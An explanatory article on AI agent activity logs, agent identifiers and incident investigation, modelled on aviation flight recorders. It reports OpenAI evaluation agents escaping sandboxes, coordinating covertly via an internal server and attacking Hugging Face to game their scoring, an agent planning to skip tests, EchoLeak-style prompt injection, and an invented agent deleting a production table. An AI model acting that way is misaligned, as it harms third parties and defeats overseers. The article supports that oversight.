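# Flight recorders for AI agents: the aviation comparison and proposals for mandatory activity logs

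## What does a flight recorder do, and why compare AI agents with aircraft?

A flight recorder stores data about an aircraft's flight so that investigators can work out why an accident happened. Airliners carry two kinds. The flight data recorder stores measurements of the aircraft's state and the pilots' control inputs, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the sound in the cockpit. People call them "black boxes", although manufacturers paint them bright orange so that search crews can find them in wreckage.

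Researchers, AI companies and lawmakers have proposed something similar for AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little human direction. It may run commands, query databases and send messages for hours with nobody watching. If it does damage, its operator is in much the same position as an airline that has lost an aircraft. No person saw most of what happened, so the explanation has to come from whatever data somebody arranged to keep. The proposals therefore include activity logs, which are retained records of an agent's inputs and outputs with times and identifiers. They also include labels that link an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and duties to report incidents.

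Aviation is an attractive model because investigators have used flight recorders to explain accidents that would otherwise have remained mysteries. But the recorder is the simplest part of the system, and most of its value comes from the rules and institutions around it. A proposal that copied only the recorder would miss most of that value.

### What the two recorders store

Section 121.344 of the US federal aviation regulations, *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, sets the requirements for data recorders. The text in force in August 2026, available in the government's online edition (eCFR), lists 91 parameters, or separately recorded quantities. Jet and turboprop airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88. The other three apply only to the Boeing 737 and concern its rudder system.

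The list begins with time, altitude, airspeed and heading. For pitch (nose up or nose down), the recorder also stores the pilot's input, the position of the control surface that the input should have moved, and the aircraft's resulting attitude, so that an investigator can tell a pilot's mistake from a jammed surface. The list covers automation too, including whether the autopilot was on, which mode the automatic flight control system was in and whether a computer had failed.

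The rule also sets a range, an accuracy and a sampling interval for each parameter, and it requires the airline to keep the documents that convert stored values into engineering units. Without those documents, an investigator could recover an intact memory chip and still not know what the numbers meant. The recorder must run continuously from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll. It keeps at least the last 25 hours of operation and overwrites anything older.

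The cockpit voice recorder stores radio traffic, the crew's conversation with each other and with the cabin, and other sounds in the cockpit. A microphone in the overhead panel, usually between the two pilots, picks up engine noise, clicks, pops and warning tones. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), engine noise helps investigators work out engine speed, and the other sounds help them fix the time of particular events. The recorder runs from the moment the aircraft has power until the power goes off.

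Both devices have to survive the accident they record. The international specification requires them to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the acceleration of gravity and temperatures above 1,000 °C. Manufacturers wrap the memory in insulation inside a steel or titanium shell, and aircraft builders usually mount the unit near the tail, which is more likely to survive a crash. US rules also require a device that helps searchers find the data recorder under water. In practice this is a beacon that emits ultrasonic pulses, and older models do so for about 30 days.

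### How they became compulsory

In 1953 David Warren, a scientist at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne, conceived of a device that would record both instrument readings and cockpit voices. He described the idea in a report the next year, built a prototype in 1956 and had a combined data and voice unit by 1958. François Hussenot and Paul Beaudouin had already built a recorder in France in 1939 that traced readings onto photographic film, but it was used for test flights, and each film could be used only once. Warren intended his device for investigating civilian crashes from the start. Aviation authorities showed little interest until Robert Hardingham, the secretary of the British Air Registration Board, saw the prototype in 1958 and arranged a demonstration in Britain.

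Britain made data recorders compulsory in stages from 1965, beginning with new turbine-engined passenger aircraft. The United States had introduced a much cruder requirement earlier. PlaneFYI's *Flight Data Recorder (FDR)*, an online aviation reference, dates it to 1958 and lists five parameters (altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and time), which early devices scratched onto metal foil or stored on wire. Voice recorders followed in the United States in 1966 and kept 30 minutes of sound.

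Recording pilots' voices met resistance that recording airspeed did not. When Edmund Boniface, an engineer at the aircraft maker Lockheed, filed for a US patent on a cockpit sound recorder in 1961, some saw it as an invasion of privacy. He filed again in 1963, adding a switch that let the pilot erase the tape after a safe landing. When the FAA proposed in 2023 to lengthen voice recordings from 2 hours to 25, it received 114 comments, and 37 commenters, including several pilots' unions, raised privacy concerns. They feared leaks, discipline and prosecution. Some also argued that longer recordings could reduce safety, because crews catch each other's mistakes by talking freely, and pilots who expect an employer to hear a whole day's conversation may start to censor themselves. The FAA went ahead because it judged that the value to investigators outweighed the privacy concerns and that the law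 already limited how the FAA could use the recordings.

The FAA gave too little weight to the unions' objection about self-censorship. A recorder that changed how crews talk would partly undermine the safety it was meant to improve. It would take evidence to settle whether longer recordings have that effect, but the FAA responded mostly by citing its rules on handling the data.

### What the recorders changed after Air France 447

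Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. For almost two years, investigators at the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation authority, had only floating debris and the automatic messages the aircraft had sent before it disappeared. They issued several safety recommendations based on this evidence, but wrote in *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011) that it had given them no hope of fully understanding the accident.

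Searchers found the wreckage in April 2011, at a depth of 3,900 metres. According to the chronology in the BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 registered F-GZCP and operated by Air France*, they recovered the voice recorder on 3 May, and investigators began the read-out on 13 May. By the end of July the investigators could time the events of the flight's last minutes to the second.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. This first false reading lasted only 29 seconds. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The engines worked throughout and the control surfaces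 followed the pilots' inputs, but the aircraft was still falling at almost 11,000 feet a minute when the recordings stopped at 2:14:28.

Investigators needed both recorders to establish much of this. The flight data showed the stall warning and the nose-up inputs, but only the cockpit audio could show that one pilot had announced the loss of the speed readings, that neither pilot called for the procedure for that failure, and that neither mentioned the stall warning. The data also showed that the warning's design could mislead pilots. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the aircraft's computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot eventually, and correctly, lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned.

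The explanation therefore shifted from frozen probes to how the crew lost control of an aircraft they could still have flown, and to the training and cockpit design that had left them badly prepared. These explanations lead to different fixes. However, the recorders did not capture the behaviour of the flight director, a pair of bars on the pilot's display that shows which way to steer. AIN's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) recounts that investigators had to reconstruct it, which mattered because the bars may have been directing the pilot to pull up. Investigators also had to interpret the recorded data, and a human factors group spent the last four months of 2011 studying the conduct of the flight.

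### Alaska Airlines 1282 and the move to 25 hours

The recording from another flight was lost even though the recorder was undamaged. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The crew of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 landed safely, with eight people slightly hurt. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and continued running after the aircraft had parked. The airline's manual told crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker once the aircraft was secure, if possible, but by the time maintenance staff came to do it, the recorder had already recorded over the sound of the accident.

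The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, could still establish the cause. Its *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traced the accident to four bolts that workers at Boeing's factory had removed and never put back. The evidence was the undamaged metal around the bolt holes and the aircraft's manufacturing history, which lacked the paperwork that should have documented the removal. A cockpit recording would not have supplied this evidence. The missing audio left a narrower question unanswered. The captain and a flight attendant had tried several times to speak over the interphone and failed, and the NTSB could not tell whether noise was the only reason or whether equipment or procedures also needed fixing.

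A voice recorder that keeps only the last two hours of audio can lose the evidence of a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A crash cuts the recorder's power and so preserves the audio, but after a near miss the aircraft flies on and the recorder keeps recording over it. In July 2017 an Air Canada crew in San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway, descended to 100 feet and passed over an aircraft waiting there. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the recording had been overwritten. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered by overwritten audio. Ten of them concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be.

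The NTSB asked for 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in 2018. International and European rules already called for them on heavy aircraft built from 2021. The FAA's proposal of December 2023 covered only newly built aircraft, but in 2024 Congress included existing airliners too. The FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators dated 10 August 2026, gives the current deadlines. Airliners built on or after 16 May 2025 must have a 25-hour recorder, and existing ones must have one by 16 May 2030. The requirement starts later for some newly built smaller aircraft, in 2027 and 2029.

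The last retrofit will come more than eleven years after the recommendation, even though nearly everyone in the field regarded the change as technically easy. The FAA put the price difference between a 2-hour and a 25-hour unit at about $5,200 at most. Replacing recorders in aircraft already flying was the expensive part. The FAA estimated that the equipment would cost roughly $580 million, but the NTSB thought this estimate counted too many aircraft.

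### The five parts of the system

These cases involve a good deal more than two metal boxes. Aviation's system has five parts:

1. A standard list of data. Investigators know in advance what they will find and in what units. The list is also open to correction. According to the FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997), the NTSB recommended additional parameters after accidents to two Boeing 737s, both of which had carried data recorders.
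2. A legal duty to carry the recorder. An airline may not operate the aircraft without one, so the decision does not depend on whether its managers expect the data to flatter them. The duty varies with age. Some airliners built before October 1991 need record only 18 parameters.
3. Protection of the record from the event. For aircraft this means the armoured casing, the position in the tail and, in the latest designs, a battery in case the electrical supply fails. Alaska 1282 adds protection from ordinary operation after the event, which no casing provides.
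4. An independent investigator. The BEA and the NTSB are separate from the airline and the manufacturer, and their task is to prevent the next accident and not to assign blame for the last one.
5. A channel that turns findings into changes across a fleet. Aircraft of one type share a design, so a fault in one is probably a fault in hundreds. Regulators can order a repair to all of them.

The channel is the easiest of these to overrate, because investigators can only recommend changes. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) addressed 41 recommendations to regulators and other authorities in several countries, and it also records changes to equipment and training at Air France. But when the NTSB asked the FAA in 2011 to require hands-on training in how crews communicate when they wear oxygen masks, the FAA issued guidance and declined to make a rule. In 2024 the pilots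 of Alaska 1282 took off their masks, did not complete the steps that switch the microphones back, and could not hear each other or air traffic control until they put the masks on again. The loss of communication did not affect the landing. The crew's training for that aircraft model had covered the differences in its masks and microphones on a single computer-based slide, and neither pilot had practised the procedure in a simulator for that model.

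A missing part can make the others useless. Alaska 1282 had a compulsory, working recorder and a capable investigator, but the recorder held nothing useful to the investigation.

### The recorder that airlines read every week

Crash recorders are for rare events, and their data usually goes unread. Many airliners also carry a quick access recorder for daily use. It stores much the same data as the flight data recorder, often with more parameters, but it doesn't have to survive a crash, so maintenance staff can get at the data easily. In a practice called flight data monitoring, airlines use software to search the data from ordinary flights for departures from normal limits, such as an approach that was too fast or a hard landing. Although one hard landing may mean nothing, forty at the same airport suggest a problem with the procedure there, which the airline can deal with before anyone is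 hurt.

The two purposes overlap. When the FAA first proposed the longer parameter list that became the 1997 rule, it said the list would make investigations more thorough and give the industry a chance to spot trends and make changes before an accident. The distinction matters for AI agents because a log kept only for investigating disasters can stay sealed in storage, but someone has to read a log meant to reveal trends regularly, even when everything appears to be fine.

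### Agents, and the attack on Hugging Face

An AI model by itself only produces output such as text. A harness makes it an agent. The harness is the software around the model that passes it inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. A tool call is a single action that the agent requests outside the model, such as running a command. Given a task, the model writes some reasoning (its chain of thought), requests a tool call, uses the result to decide what to do next, and repeats these steps as needed. The transcript is the ordered record of one agent's run, including its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results. Developers often confine the agent's actions to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep them away from other systems.

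The parallel with the two recorders is fairly close. Tool calls and their results correspond to flight data, and the chain of thought roughly corresponds to cockpit voice recordings. Agents also resemble a fleet of aircraft, since thousands may run on the same model at once and share its flaws. The main difference in construction is that an aircraft's recorder is a separate sealed unit, whereas the software that writes an agent's transcript is commonly part of the system the agent works in.

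The obvious test case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI started a round of cybersecurity evaluations that set its agents to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. They also reached the internet through that server. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for clues about how the evaluation scored their answers.

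Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July. The company had reconstructed the intrusion from more than 17,000 logged events but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and, according to its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), disclosed its involvement the next day.

Two reports followed on 26 August. OpenAI's ran to 37 pages, and an outside report by METR and Redwood Research ran to 91 (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, had access to over a thousand transcripts. Hundreds of agents carried out the attack together, so no single transcript covered it in the way that one aircraft's recorders cover a crash.

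Some warning signs appeared before the evaluation. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model chiefly responsible, it found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had become more frequent as the run went on. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident on the same server in early July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant. This looks more like a lapse in routine monitoring than the lack of a crash recorder, though OpenAI searched with hindsight, using monitoring it had by then adjusted to catch this behaviour.

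## What would an AI agent's activity log record?

Airliners' flight data recorders follow a standard list of parameters, but AI agents have no agreed equivalent. Researchers have proposed lists since 2017, and these have grown longer as attention moved from physical robots to software that can access a company's databases.

### From robots to software agents

In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder that would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal state. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust robots without it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the box should store the states of the robot's "ethical governor", the component that checks its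 actions against ethical rules, so that an investigator could find out exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That was a reasonable hope for a robot with written rules, but a language model does not choose its next action by rules that someone wrote down.

Winfield's group built black boxes for two robots, the e-puck and the MIRO (Robohub, *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box*, 2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues then drafted a standard in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) that specifies the format almost character by character. One record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person with contact details. The others describe the robot's operation, with suggested defaults of motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten, and user commands whenever they arrive. Each motor has separate fields for its commanded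 and actual positions, much as an aircraft's recorder stores both the pilot's input and the control surface's movement. Another field holds the robot's decision, with an optional reason such as "obstacle detected".

Data may flow only from the robot to the box, so that recording can't affect the robot's behaviour. The draft states in a footnote that a robot which consulted its own box to answer "Why did you just do that?" would break this rule. A bigger weakness is that almost every operational field is optional, so a manufacturer could comply while storing little more than times and checksums (short codes that reveal corrupted data). Once the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest, as in a cockpit voice recorder.

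Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues (2021), in *Governing AI safety through independent audits*, were more concerned with who would read the records. They proposed independent audits of highly automated systems, based on advance risk assessments, audit trails of the system's operation, and checks that it follows each jurisdiction's rules. An auditor may examine a system that has never failed, so an audit trail has to be useful during normal operation too, like the quick access recorders that airlines read routinely. The paper's co-authors included Jirotka and Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB.

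*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these proposals to deal mainly with software agents. It defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assesses three ways to get it: agent identifiers, activity logs, and real-time monitoring, which examines an agent's activity as it happens so that someone can intervene.

Monitoring does not require a stored log. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message immediately without anyone keeping the chat history. But a monitor can detect only what is recognisable at the time, such as an agent using a forbidden tool. If a company's hiring agent is slightly biased, the pattern may be visible only across many decisions over a long period, and finding it requires logs. Chan and colleagues did not call for any of the three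 measures to be compulsory. They wanted more research first, including on the harm the measures could do.

### What to keep, and what each item can show

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, turned the general idea into a list. They started from the causes an investigator might suspect, whether in the system's design, its circumstances or the agent's handling of the task, and asked what information would help to confirm or rule out each one. They want the companies that develop and run agents to retain the following:

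- **Prompts.** These include the user's request and the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model. They show whether the request was ambiguous and whether the standing instructions caused the trouble. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
- **External information.** Web pages, emails and search results that reached the model can reveal a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read.
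- **Reasoning.** The chain of thought may contain a false assumption or an open statement of a bad plan. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed that it meant to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. Ezell and colleagues caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.
- **Actions and responses.** These show what the agent requested and what it told the user, which may differ.
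- **Harness logs.** Ezell and colleagues call the harness "scaffolding" and want separate inputs and outputs for each of its parts, such as filters and the code that interprets the model's output. If an agent fails to fix a bug, these logs can show that the harness never passed on all the error messages.
- **System version and settings.** Investigators need the exact version to rerun the event, and a history of changes to see whether a recent update introduced the fault. The version also lets them group incidents that involve the same system.
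- **Tool details.** These include how the agent gained access, any errors, and the state of the tool before, during and after its use. For a shopping agent, the state would include the contents of the cart. It shows what the agent changed, which the agent's own account may get wrong.

Timestamps and identifiers link these items. The log of inputs and outputs will already contain much of the tool information, but not all of it. For example, a browsing agent's log may consist of screenshots, which would not show that the user had accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

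Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for the list with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed in 2025. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without any action by the user. The public advisories describe the attack but not what happened inside the agent. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a trusted request, which would require better separation of data from commands. Or it may have identified them as suspicious and followed them anyway, which would require changing how the model responds to suspicious commands. A record of the model's inputs and reasoning could have helped show which failure occurred.

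In September 2026, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues) extended the list for cases in which someone attacks an agent. Drawing on 23 experts from universities and industry, the paper describes an agent incident as a trajectory, a sequence of steps that ends in the harmful state. An incident with a simpler AI system may involve only one input and one output, but the decisive event in an agent incident could be a sentence the agent saved to its memory days earlier. The paper therefore adds to the list all reads from and writes to memory, the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the work, and the messages that agents send one another. Those messages would have been essential for explaining the attack on Hugging Face.

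Pustozerova and colleagues also want the log to record both what an agent was designed to do and what it did. It would list the tools the agent could use and those it used, and the autonomy its designers allowed and the autonomy it exercised. If a company's rules require a person to approve each payment, but staff have switched the approvals off to save time, only the record of the autonomy exercised would show this. The researchers don't specify which items should be mandatory. This matters because, as the draft standard for robots showed, a long list guarantees little when most of it is optional.

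### The log of a deleted customer table

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds earlier in the year. The following case is invented, but it is of the same kind. An engineer asks an agent to clear old rows from a test database, which holds dummy data for trying out software. The agent deletes the customer table in production, the live database that the business depends on. A full log might read:

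1. **14:02:05, configuration.** Model version, harness version and run identifier. The system prompt tells the agent to ask a person before deleting anything in production. The agent is using a maintenance account that can change both databases.
2. **14:02:06, user prompt.** "Clear customer rows older than two years from the test database."
3. **14:02:19, external information.** The agent opens the team's instructions, which state that a script called purge.py always connects to the test database.
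4. **14:02:31, tool state before.** The script's settings file contains the address of the production server, where the customer table has 48,210 rows.
5. **14:02:40, reasoning.** "Deleting the rows one by one will be slow. This is test data, so I can drop the whole table and reload it from the sample file."
6. **14:02:44, tool call.** The agent requests the command "purge.py --drop customers".
7. **14:02:44, harness log.** A permission filter finds purge.py on its list of approved scripts and runs the command without asking anyone.
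8. **14:02:53, tool result and state after.** The script returns "Done". The customer table is gone from the production server, and the test database is unchanged.

Each entry answers a question that the others leave open:

| Investigator's question | Entry | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Which system did this, and under what rules? | 1 | Engineers may test a different version and wrongly conclude that the fault has gone. Nobody knows whether the agent broke a rule or never had one. |
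| What did the engineer ask for? | 2 | A bad instruction looks the same as a good instruction badly carried out. |
| Why did the agent believe it was working on test data? | 3 | The belief looks like the agent's own invention, and the wrong instructions stay in place for the next run. |
| Which database would the script change? | 4 | Nothing connects a request about test data with a loss in production. |
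| Why drop the table when the task was to clear old rows? | 5 | The investigator can see the shortcut but has to guess at the reason. |
| What did the agent run? | 6 | Anyone with access to the maintenance account is a suspect. |
| Did a person approve it? | 7 | A missing safeguard looks the same as a careless click. |
| What was lost, and where? | 8 | "Done" is all there is, and it sounds like success. |

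An ordinary transcript would contain the prompt, the instructions, the reasoning, the command and the word "Done". It would be coherent but misleading, because it would show an agent working on test data and finishing without an error. Someone who had only the transcript might well look elsewhere for the cause.

The entries missing from the transcript also affect what the company would fix. If it had only the transcript and did suspect the agent, it would probably blame the shortcut in entry 5 and tell the model to be more careful. The agent was partly to blame, because it never checked which server the script would contact and chose a far more destructive method than the task required. But the full log also shows a wrong settings file, instructions that nobody had corrected, a filter that approved scripts by name without checking what they did, and an account with more permissions than a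 test job needed. Any of these could also cause problems for a different model or a person.

### Is the harness the flight recorder?

In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Justin Boitano, who runs Nvidia's enterprise computing business, describes the harness as an agent's flight recorder because it has "visibility into everything the agent is doing". He was explaining SAFE, an incident-reporting scheme proposed by an alliance of more than 120 organisations, and argued that cybersecurity experts could recommend better controls if they had access to such records after an accident.

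There is a good case for his view, because everything the model receives and every action it requests pass through the harness. The harness can therefore record both without relying on the model to report them. It can store exactly what it showed the model, whereas the recorders on Air France 447 did not store what the flight director showed the pilots.

But the harness doesn't record everything, even if nobody has tampered with it. In the deleted-table case, the harness passes the command to the operating system, waits nine seconds and gets back the word "Done". During those nine seconds, purge.py reads its settings file, connects to the production server, logs in and sends the command to delete the table. None of this passes through the harness unless the script prints it. A program can also start other programs, which may keep running after the tool call has returned. In aviation terms,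 the harness has recorded the pilot's input and the instrument reading, but not the position of the control surface.

How much goes unseen depends on the tool. A tool that does one fixed thing, such as looking up an order, leaves little unseen between the request and the result. A command line can leave more unseen because it lets the agent run almost any program. If the agent wrote the program, the harness will normally have its text, and an investigator can work out what it was likely to do. To do the same for purge.py, the investigator would need the version of the script that ran and the settings file as it stood at 14:02.

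Recent guidance treats these hidden effects as separate data. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and elsewhere, reports that almost all logs contain the model's inputs and outputs. An agent's log may also contain file operations and network requests inside the sandbox. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise list actions on the operating system separately from tool calls and their responses.

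The missing data has to come from other systems. An operating system can log which files a program opened and which addresses it contacted, and a database server can log the deletion and the account used to make it. Chan and colleagues expected that the company running the agent would be better placed to see how a tool affected the agent, while the tool's provider might know more about what happened to the tool. In July, Hugging Face had only its own records, which did not identify the model.

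Joining the two kinds of record requires a common identifier for the run and clocks that agree closely enough to put events in order. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn of a "semantic gap" between low-level events and their meaning. A log may show that an agent clicked on a certain part of a web page, but the investigator needs to know that it pressed "approve".

According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), a safety platform that Nvidia itself introduced in September includes a watchdog that monitors agents from separate hardware, outside the harness. The harness is still the best single place to record an agent, but a log kept only there would miss entry 4 and half of entry 8, which together explain how a job on test data destroyed a live table.

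### How much to keep, and for how long

The text of a log takes little storage. Dubois and colleagues describe an evaluation with 400 runs, each allowed up to 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). At roughly four characters a token, the longest possible run would produce about 10 megabytes, and all 400 at most about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Screen images take more space, and the state of tools can take far more. Copying an entire production database before every command, for example, would be impractical. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a workable rule for an agent's memory and data sources, which is to log a version number where one exists, and the full contents only where there is no versioning or where the agent can change the data. In the deleted-table case, the server's address and a row count would have been enough to explain the accident, although recovering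 the customer data would still have required a backup.

Reading the logs takes more work than storing them. Dubois and colleagues consider it impractical to read every transcript in a large collection, and they show why keyword searches are a poor substitute. To learn how often agents had refused parts of a task, they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because the models had worded them differently.

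Privacy is the more serious objection. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over enough of a person's activities, information about the agents becomes information about the person, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. The log of an agent that handles someone's email will contain the email, including messages from people who never chose to deal with an agent. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately cause an incident to make the victim reveal secrets in its report. They also want to record the authentication tokens an agent used. That seems unwise if it means storing the tokens themselves, because anyone who stole the log could use a live token like a password. A fingerprint of each token would let investigators trace its use without that risk.

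A company can reduce these dangers by disclosing less than it keeps. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in an incident report and have the company hold the complete ones in case an investigator needs them. Chan and colleagues would limit access further, so that some readers see only summary statistics and others see records without names. Anyone who wanted identifiable records would have to show a compelling need, perhaps to an outside adjudicator. These limits reduce the risks of disclosure, but someone could still steal the complete log, or its holder could misuse it.

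Retention periods were already short when these proposals appeared. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar system, in which a company can extend the default period if an incident needs more investigation. But somebody has to notice the incident before the default period ends. Alaska 1282 lost its cockpit audio even though the crew knew at once that something had gone wrong, and an agent's failure may be much less obvious than a hole in the fuselage. Pustozerova and colleagues mention attacks that build up gradually, and the earliest evidence of these may be deleted before anyone recognises the pattern.

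Both Chan and colleagues and Ezell and colleagues therefore want detail and retention to increase with risk. An agent that trades on financial markets might be monitored at least as strictly as human traders are. Logs might also be kept longer when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's account or reads material about weapons. This is better than one rule for everything, since few people would accept a two-year record of an agent that corrects their spelling. But it requires someone to judge the risk beforehand, and "clear old rows from a test database" sounds harmless, even though the danger came from an account that could also delete production data. Companies should therefore base the level of logging mainly on what an agent can access, and much less on how someone describes the task.

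Incidents are hardest to investigate when the AI company keeps no data. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered approved customers agreements under which they do not store data by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse. Such rules would not help an honest customer whose agent deletes the wrong database table. That customer could keep a log on its own systems, which would preserve the evidence without giving it to the AI company. When people run downloadable models on their own hardware, there may be no company involved, and they decide whether to keep a log.

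## How would a record show which agent acted, and for whom?

An aircraft has a registration painted on its fuselage, one operator and, on any given flight, one crew. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) takes the registration as a model for identifying AI systems, because it links an aircraft to its maintenance and incident history. Unlike an aircraft, an agent can run as a thousand copies at once, start other agents to do parts of its work, and log in with someone else's account. A log may therefore contain every command without showing whose agent issued them.

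### What an identifier could name

An agent identifier is a label for an agent, or for one of its runs, that shows which system it is and who answers for it. It can name things at several levels. In the invented case of the deleted customer table, they would be:

| Level | In the deleted-table case | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model that the agent ran on | Shows which other agents may share a flaw |
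| System | The model with its harness, tools and settings | Shows which version to test |
| Instance | The single run that began at 14:02 | Shows which log to open |
| User | The engineer who typed the request | Shows whom to ask what the request meant |
| Responsible organisation | The engineer's employer | Shows who must answer for the loss |

Existing labels are weakest at identifying an instance, which Chan and colleagues define roughly as one user's session with a system and that session's history. Two instances of one model can behave quite differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. A user account does not distinguish between agents run by the same person, and a token for a hotel-booking service identifies its holder only to that service. Chan and colleagues propose an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance, linked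 to other information such as documentation and past incidents.

Copying makes this harder. If a user asks an agent to redo an answer and then continues from both versions, there are two agents with a common past. Chan and colleagues propose giving each branch a new identifier that links back to the original, and doing the same for agents that other agents start. In one of their examples, somebody sets an agent to make scam phone calls, and the agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies. If the telephone company stores each caller's identifier with the call record, the police can follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to do this anyway by tracing internet addresses, though more slowly, and that a user can break the chain by copying one agent's inputs into a new session by hand.

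Agents are not legal persons, so the record also has to lead to somebody who is. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this link "identity binding" and compare it to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities look up the driver's name without displaying it to everyone. An intermediary could likewise hold the identity of an agent's user and release it only to authorised parties, for example for legal action. This seems the right default, because an identifier that showed a name to every website would let anyone follow a person's agents around the internet, and the paper warns that less anonymity could deter whistleblowers.

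### How a third party could check it

A service has to use cryptography to check an agent's identity, because any program can copy an identifier that an agent announces. The service can't rely on recognising an agent by its behaviour either, since the same prompt can lead to materially different actions each time, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology.

In their paper on IDs, Chan and colleagues consider three ways to cheat. An attacker could alter a genuine identifier on its way to the service, invent one and claim that a reputable company issued it, or attach a genuine identifier to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration. To protect against invented identifiers, the issuer digitally signs each one with a private key, and anyone can confirm the signature with the matching public key. To stop an attacker from reusing a genuine identifier,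 the issuer has to tie it to the specific output or request that the agent sends. Even then, the service learns only which company vouches for the agent. It must still decide whether to trust that company, which may have signed something inaccurate.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, bring in the person behind the agent. They want a service to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted the action. Their scheme extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that already let someone allow a calendar application to read bookings from an airline's website. Suppose a traveller wants an agent to book a flight for no more than $400:

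1. The traveller logs in with an identity provider, which issues a signed token with information about the traveller.
2. The traveller, or the AI company in the background, registers the agent with the same provider. The agent has a token of its own, which contains its identifier and may describe its capabilities and limits.
3. The traveller signs a third token, which delegates the task. It contains a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each of the other two, sets the $400 limit and gives an expiry time. It can also give an address where a service can check whether the traveller has withdrawn permission.
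4. The airline checks the signatures, recalculates the fingerprints and compares the request with the limit. If somebody has substituted another agent's token, its fingerprint will not match the one that the traveller signed.

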